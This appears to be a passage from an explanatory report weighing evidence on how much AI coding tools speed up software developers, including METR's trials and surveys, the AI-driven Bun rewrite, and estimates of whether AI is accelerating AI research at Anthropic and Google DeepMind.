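The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well. One developer, who had never used a particular feature of the version-control program Git, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said that no AI agent could beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. The 16 developers mostly worked on code they knew well, so METR warned against applying the result to most programmers, to new projects or to later models.

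Earlier trials had found large gains under different conditions. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggests the next lines of code, finished 56% faster. Models' training data contains many such servers, and the programmers didn't have to fit their code into a large existing codebase.

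*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes three other experiments, run inside companies with 4,867 developers in total. They found that AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. These experiments were far bigger than METR's and used real work. But they counted pull requests, which are changes a programmer submits for review, and a developer with an assistant might divide the same work into more of them.

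*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes METR's trial as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers. Independence matters because a company that sells an assistant has a reason to test it on tasks it does well. Still, the results do not contradict one another, because an assistant could halve the time a novice needs to write a standard web server and also slow down an expert who is repairing familiar code.

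### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can complete a whole task on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results, which cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval for the change from −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%.

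Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable evidence of the real effect. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

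The tasks that developers withheld from the trial were probably those on which AI helped most. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. A hypothetical developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI, and AI cuts that time by 5%. A tenth task takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a reduction of 50%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will measure a reduction of only 5%.

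Other problems made the results harder to interpret. One developer did none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran an agent often did something else while they waited and did not know how much time to record. According to METR (2026), the measured figures are probably a lower limit on the true speed-up. It also notes that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, so the bias may be limited.

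In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the published data to estimate how large the bias could be. Developers were about 6% faster with AI overall, and 12% faster on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. If half of the possible data were missing and resembled the best results in the sample, the overall speed-up would be around 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, but 20% is not an upper limit, because a 20-hour task that AI can do in 2 hours may be unlike anything developers submitted.

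METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. Results from the ten developers who took part in both trials support this. With AI, their tasks took 19% longer in the first trial and 18% less time in the second. If the trials were otherwise comparable, a shift this large would happen by chance only about once in 40 times. But these developers chose to return, and the second trial measured a different selection of their work.

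### Speed gain and value gain

Even a perfect measurement of time would leave out how useful the work was. Speed gain is how much faster people complete given tasks with AI, and value gain is how much more useful work results:

speed gain = time the tasks would take without AI / time they take with AI

value gain = value of the work done with AI / value of the work done in the same time without it

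The two gains are roughly equal if people do the same tasks as before and use the saved time equally well. They differ when AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing things they would otherwise have skipped.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 36 hours on her usual research, where AI does not help her, and 4 hours using AI to build a website for her project. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and the whole week's work 156, so her speed gain is 156/40, or 3.9. But she would never have spent three weeks on a website. If the website is worth as much to her as 6 hours of research, her week produced the value of 42 hours of research, and her value gain is 42/40, or 1.05. If it is worth only 2 hours of research, she would have done better to spend the 4 hours on research, although her speed gain would still be 3.9.

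The difference can go the other way when AI makes an important task possible. If the website brought in the collaborators who made the project succeed, it could be worth more than the rest of the week's work, and perhaps more than the 120 hours it would have taken to build by hand.

"Four times faster" can also mean different things for a whole working day, even if AI adds no new kinds of task. Suppose a programmer used to spend 4 hours coding and 4 hours in meetings, and AI makes coding four times faster. The same work now takes 5 hours instead of 8, a speed gain of 1.6. If she keeps coding for 4 hours a day, she does in 8 hours what used to take 20 (16 of coding and 4 of meetings), a speed gain of 2.5. The higher figure is useful only if there is four times as much code worth writing.

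### What 349 technical workers reported

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked how much AI increased the speed and the value of people's work. The 349 respondents, who answered between February and April, included software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. Their median estimate of the speed gain was 3x. Their median answers to three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. For one question, they estimated how long they would need without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire.

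METR had expected people to report a larger gain in speed than in value, and thought the gap might be even larger. It is harder to tell whether either number is accurate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. Respondents also put their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3, close to the speedup that developers in the first trial believed they were getting when AI was slowing them down. Most respondents did different work, so 1.3 could be right for them, but the trial is a reason not to accept such a figure without other evidence.

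METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. Knowing about the trial may have made their estimates more accurate, an explanation METR weakly favours, or it may have made them too cautious. Their work may also be less suited to AI.

METR then examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted the agents had. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value. The last two had given too little information to judge. None of the seven was a convincing example of a tenfold gain in value, though seven is a small sample and valuable work may not be public.

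The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. This may not be better evidence than an estimate of productivity, because nobody had to pay, METR used an AI model to estimate the salaries, and people might also pay to make their work less tiring.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Because trials have become harder to run, METR also looked for evidence in 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts. METR compared this with the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

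Depending on the person, the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on each person's productivity gain, because they cover only the tasks that people chose to give to the agent. The model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's in the 34 cases METR could compare. When several staff members estimated their own speed gains for a few days, every answer was below the figure calculated from their transcripts. This suggests that developers do not always overestimate AI, although these staff work at an organisation known for showing that developers do.

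METR found real cases of the website problem in the transcripts. In eight pieces of work by one staff member, tasks the person would have skipped without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR calls such low-value but time-consuming jobs "Cadillac tasks".

The person with the gain of 13 typically ran more than two agents at once, while the others usually ran little more than one. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they could have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But someone who uses several agents may run out of valuable tasks sooner.

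### Code that passes tests but not review

People can also overestimate how fast work is going if they count a task as done too early. An assistant may produce code that runs and passes every test, but the project's maintainers may still ask for changes before they accept it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models solve real problems from open-source projects and automated tests grade the results. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted.

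The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so even good code often fails a second review. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points below their automated test scores.

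Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke something else or did not really fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, so METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the signs of this mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

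This gap helps explain the 2025 trial. The slowdown was surprising because the best models then could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems by themselves. But the developers in the trial had to satisfy real reviewers. METR had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main functionality right on some of the same projects but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. A developer could have the main functionality within minutes and then spend longer than expected making the code acceptable to reviewers.

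AI-assisted code is not necessarily harder to maintain. Borg (2025) tested this in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. A second group then extended that code without AI and without knowing in advance whether AI had been used to write it. The second group took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. The application was simpler than the projects in METR's trial, and a single extension cannot reveal problems that build up over years.

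### More recent tools

Coding agents can do more than the assistants that most of these trials tested. In a study described in RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, 20 experienced users of GitHub Copilot completed 60% of their tasks correctly with an agent and 25% with Copilot. Their successful tasks also took about half as much active time with the agent. The study compared two kinds of AI, so it does not show how the participants would have done without either.

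*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that Microsoft developers who adopted Claude Code and a similar agent in early 2026 went on to complete more pull requests. The developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways. More pull requests also need not mean more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that coding gains at 718 companies did not fully carry through to output.

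An agent can also save time today but make later work slower. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concluded that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. A developer who does not understand the code will probably need longer to repair it, and neither timing the first task nor asking developers how fast they felt at the end of it will measure that extra time.

Studies of coding assistants still reach different conclusions. A systematic review from November 2026 is titled *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. When one study times fixed tasks, another counts pull requests and a third surveys people about how they feel, we should expect different results even if every study is sound.

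### The port of Bun

Some projects succeed so dramatically that a small average speed-up seems hard to believe. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, and the team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust prevents many such errors automatically, but translating 535,496 lines of code by hand would have taken too long.

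*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at the same time. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 Rust compiler errors and fixed the program until it passed its entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

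He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 240 working days a year, that is 720 person-days of work done in 11, a speedup of about 65 times. Nobody did the same job without agents for comparison, but his estimate would have to be more than 30 times too high for the true speedup to be below 2. The result is strong evidence that an expert with agents can do some very large jobs far faster than people could without them.

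It is weak evidence about the average. Suppose Sumner spent the other 229 working days of the year on tasks where AI made him only 1.1 times as fast. He would have done 720 + 252 = 972 days' worth of work in 240 days, for an annual speed gain of about 4, although the gain was 1.1 on 95% of his days. He could accurately report either figure, depending on whether he was asked about the whole year or a typical day.

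The value gain is harder to estimate. Sumner writes that the team would never have done the translation by hand and would have gone on fixing bugs one by one, so AI did not save the company three years of wages. The company got a Rust version of Bun, which Sumner reports has 128 fewer bugs, uses less memory and runs slightly faster. Some of those improvements came from further work after the translation. The 11 days also ended when Sumner merged the code, before users received a finished release. Eleven rounds of security review followed the merge, and the team fixed 19 known new faults that the translation had introduced.

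Bun also had unusual advantages for this method. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on computing. The old program also fully specified what the new one should do, as curl did for the agents that rewrote it. Most programming tasks begin with a vague request and no existing program to copy.

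Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, admitted that he had not thought AI was capable of the translation. But in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asked why anyone should rely on tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code to approve a million lines of new code. The tests were better suited to the translation than his question suggests, because they only had to detect differences from a working program. The Rust compiler also made many checks. His objection is still partly valid, since the tests missed all 19 new faults.

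Sumner did not expect the translation to work when he began. If it had failed after a week, probably few people would have heard of it. A company wondering whether to try the same thing would need to know about such failures too.

### Questions that personal experience can answer

Personal experience is a good guide to whether an assistant can do a particular job at all. A developer who has watched three generations of models fail to find a bug, and then sees a fourth find it, has learned that the fourth can do something the others didn't, without having to estimate how long anything would have taken. People who know their work well are also good at spotting where a model fails and, like the maintainers, can catch failures that automated tests miss. Only developers themselves can say whether AI makes their work more pleasant.

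Developers' experience is a poor guide to how much time AI saves on average. Those in METR's first trial felt faster with AI when they were actually slower, so feeling faster is weak evidence of being faster. Suppose that 95% of developers whom AI speeds up feel faster, and so do 80% of those whom it slows down. A developer who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is speeding her up should raise that to only 54% when she notices that she feels faster.

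A developer could find out more about whether AI speeds up her work by copying METR's method: listing her tasks, flipping a coin to decide whether she can use AI on each one, and logging her working time. If AI doubled her speed, about 15 tasks would usually be enough to show that it helped, but detecting a 10% time saving would take more than 600, assuming the variation METR found. She would have to include the tasks she least wants to do by hand, and the result would apply only to her own work with that year's tools.

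## What faster coding implies for AI progress as a whole

Some of the programmers who use AI assistants build AI models. If an assistant makes them faster, better models may arrive sooner, including models that are better at law, medicine or design. People therefore have a reason to watch coding closely even if they think it is quite unlike other work.

### Coding as a sample and coding as a cause

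Someone who says "AI is getting much better at coding, so AI is advancing quickly" may think that coding scores are a good guide to scores on other tasks. Or they may think that progress in coding causes progress elsewhere, because AI research depends on code and faster research would improve models at everything.

Whether coding scores predict AI's other abilities and whether faster coding speeds up AI research are separate questions. A model that wrote perfect software and could do nothing else would be useless as a sample of AI's abilities, but it could still speed up research a great deal. Coding scores might also predict every other score while research went no faster, because researchers were waiting for computing power rather than code. Correlations between benchmarks are therefore almost no evidence that faster coding speeds up research.

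Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that faster coding could speed up AI progress as a whole. It divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Major new ideas arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work.

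The argument has four steps, and each could fail:

1. Better coding models let researchers produce more useful code.
2. More useful code lets them do more research.
3. More research makes new models improve faster on the tasks that developers measure.
4. The faster improvement extends to other tasks.

The fourth step depends on how well skills transfer between fields. If each field improves only when developers work on it, faster research would make every field easier to improve, but developers would still choose which ones to work on.

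### From lines of code to research output

According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merged code has passed review and become part of the company's codebase. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of it. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

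Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, estimated how much more research this extra code might produce. Thomas Kwa works at METR, but the estimate is his own and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He used a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for how output depends on two or more inputs:

*Y* = *q*_c^β × *q*_o^(1−β)

Here *Y* is a researcher's output, *q*_c is the amount of code, *q*_o is the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and leaves the other work unchanged, output rises by a factor of

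*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

AI would then be as useful as making each researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. This figure depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time spent coding. The same formula would give 1.87 if that share were 30%, and 4.29 if it were 70%.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which a coding assistant does not supply. Kwa therefore used a second formula, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with *U*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, where *K* is the growth in computing power. With *K* held at 1, AI assistance alone multiplies the pace of research by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double the pace this way, AI would have to make researchers 3.52 times as productive, which would take about 12 times as much code in the Cobb–Douglas model.

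### Why complementarity matters less than expected

One objection is that extra code is useless unless somebody decides what to do with it. In computing, Amdahl's law describes how the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic says it already has this problem because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

Suppose that research always needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, that each used to take half of the time, and that coding becomes *g* times as fast. Output then rises by

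*U* = 1 / (0.5/*g* + 0.5)

With *g* = 8, this is 1.78. Even if coding took no time at all, output would only double.

The Cobb–Douglas formula is less strict because it lets code replace some of the other work. A researcher who can get code almost instantly might test ten ideas instead of thinking for a week about which one to test. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 for Cobb–Douglas. Kwa tried a range of values of σ, each time assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way and that their code output rises eightfold.

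| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

Research output depends little on how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code cannot easily replace other work, researchers spend less time coding once it becomes fast. To still produce eight times as much code, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which leaves them many more hours for everything else. If code replaces other work easily, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller increase in speed is enough to explain the extra code. The effects cancel best when code output rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

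The result would depend much more on σ if we knew only that people produced eight times as much code per hour. Overall output would then rise by a factor of 2.2 with σ = 0.5 and 4.5 with σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers to measure how much code people produce in total, which also reflects how they chose to spend their time.

If research required code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who used their time well would produce only as much code as their other work required, so code output could at most double. Fixed proportions therefore cannot explain Anthropic's figure, and Kwa concludes that code and other research work are not strict complements.

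But this conclusion depends on researchers using their time well. If they still spend half their time coding, out of habit or because it has become more fun, they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work. With σ at 0.5, the formula then gives a gain of 1.78 instead of 2.75. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, seven eighths of the code would be wasted and research output would not rise. Kwa admits that convenience, enjoyment and company policy also affect how people spend their time, and he cites the developers' misjudgements in METR's first trial.

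### Longer code and less useful code

AI may also use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In that trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). The interval is wide and the tools were much older, so the figure is only a rough guide. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives 2.1 times the output per researcher and about 1.5 times the pace of research.

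Anthropic's code output per person rose to 2.5 times its earlier level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than a factor of two in this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when it began and, by most accounts, the newer models are not much wordier. But he adds that people who no longer have time to read their code may let it get longer.

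Some of the extra code may have little value. METR's staff have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Here too, the speed gain differs from the value gain. To account for this, Kwa divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes work much more. Under these assumptions, output per researcher rises by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 if the code is also 1.83 times as long. Separately, code for products such as Claude Code can be valuable to the company without helping to build the next model.

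Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, agreed a doubling of individual output was plausible but thought Kwa relied too much on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is only about 2.7 times. The same formulas then give 1.6 times the output per researcher and 1.3 times the pace of research. Kwa's central estimate, 2.5 times the output per researcher, implies about 1.65 times the pace.

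These figures may also be too low, because they assume that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's first estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The code figures make some acceleration likely, but they cannot show whether it is closer to 30% or 100%.

### Anthropic's own estimates

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, if taken literally, this would help the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then move 2.1 times as fast.

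Anthropic's official estimate was lower. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. It also said that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. Kwa notes that Anthropic's estimate does not contradict his, since overall progress would still be less than twice as fast if each researcher produced 2.83 times as much. But Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders cannot check its estimate.

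In May, METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said the survey was little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its more lasting objection was that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

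Anthropic has since tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then showed a model only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. A second model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher or the first model had chosen better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview 64%. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. The rise from 51% to 64% is a sign of progress, but it does not show that models choose research directions better than people do.

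### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment at length.

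The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends a good deal on three unreleased models. Zvi notes that with released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Todd had judged in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it was too early to tell.

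Faster progress does not by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration that came with reasoning models, so a new training method can also speed up progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. It thought any of these might have started the acceleration, but did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

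METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, it would have been 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to Kwa's result, but that may be partly luck because the two estimates use different baselines. Kwa compared code from the second quarter of 2026 with a period before coding agents, while METR's baseline includes months when researchers were already using them.

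Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several of METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave little weight to informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold gain would make research 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's range.

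Readers cannot check the most important part of the argument because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR's own team also disagreed about some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

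The April statement and the November report can both be right, since the models improved a lot in between. But the exact size of the effect now matters in practice, because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has probably already passed that point, but METR's central figures are slightly below it if only the part of the acceleration caused by AI counts.

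### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model published in October 2026. According to the news site Decrypt, the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

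According to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, AI was writing more than 75% of Google DeepMind's code by then, although only 11.9% of code changes in September needed very little human input. Across Google, AI's share of new code had risen from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

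The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of research speed. It was fairly similar at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, yet one company seems to have doubled its pace and the other reported no significant change. The share also doesn't show how much code a company produces in total. If AI writes 75% of the code, total output has quadrupled if people still write as much as they used to, but hasn't changed if they write only a quarter as much.

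A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he told the Financial Times that he attributed the faster development and better performance of recent Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no big, sudden change.

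The two accounts cover partly different periods, since the report ended with Argon, in September, while Kavukcuoglu was also talking about three models that followed in October and November. Four releases in seven weeks may also reflect better organisation, or several projects finishing together, rather than faster growth in capability. And AI could contribute a lot to research without changing the overall pace, if other sources of progress were declining at the same time. Still, the October report gave figures and the interview apparently did not, so the report is better evidence, at least for the period before October.

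### Measurements that would settle the question

Some of the uncertainty in Kwa's estimate would be easy to reduce. Anthropic could take samples of code written by people and by AI, remove every line that doesn't affect what the programs do, and compare what is left. It could also count research code separately from product code. Records of how researchers spend their time would help too. If coding now takes about 17% of their time, code probably does not replace other work easily. If it takes 83%, either code is a very good substitute for other work or people are writing too much of it, and only the results of their projects could show which.

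A company could also run an experiment without asking anyone to give up AI. When a new internal model is ready, the company could give it to a random half of its research teams first and to the rest a few weeks later. Comparing the two groups' results would show how much more the new model helps than the old one, but not how much AI helps overall.

The most useful figure for separating AI's contribution from growth in computing power would be how much computing power Anthropic needs to reach a fixed level of capability, and how quickly that amount is falling. METR saw such data at Anthropic, but the public did not. Comparing companies would require scoring all their models, including unreleased ones, on a single index and dating each model by when its training finished. If developers that use little AI in their research had sped up as much as Anthropic, something other than AI assistance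 would probably be responsible.

None of these measurements would show whether faster research helps with work that is hard to check. To find out, we would need to test whether scores on benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index, with the scaffold held fixed, are also rising twice as fast as before. In METR's 2025 estimates, visual computer use was nearly two years behind software. If faster research doubled the pace in both fields, the gap would shrink to about one year, but if it helped only with software, the gap would grow.
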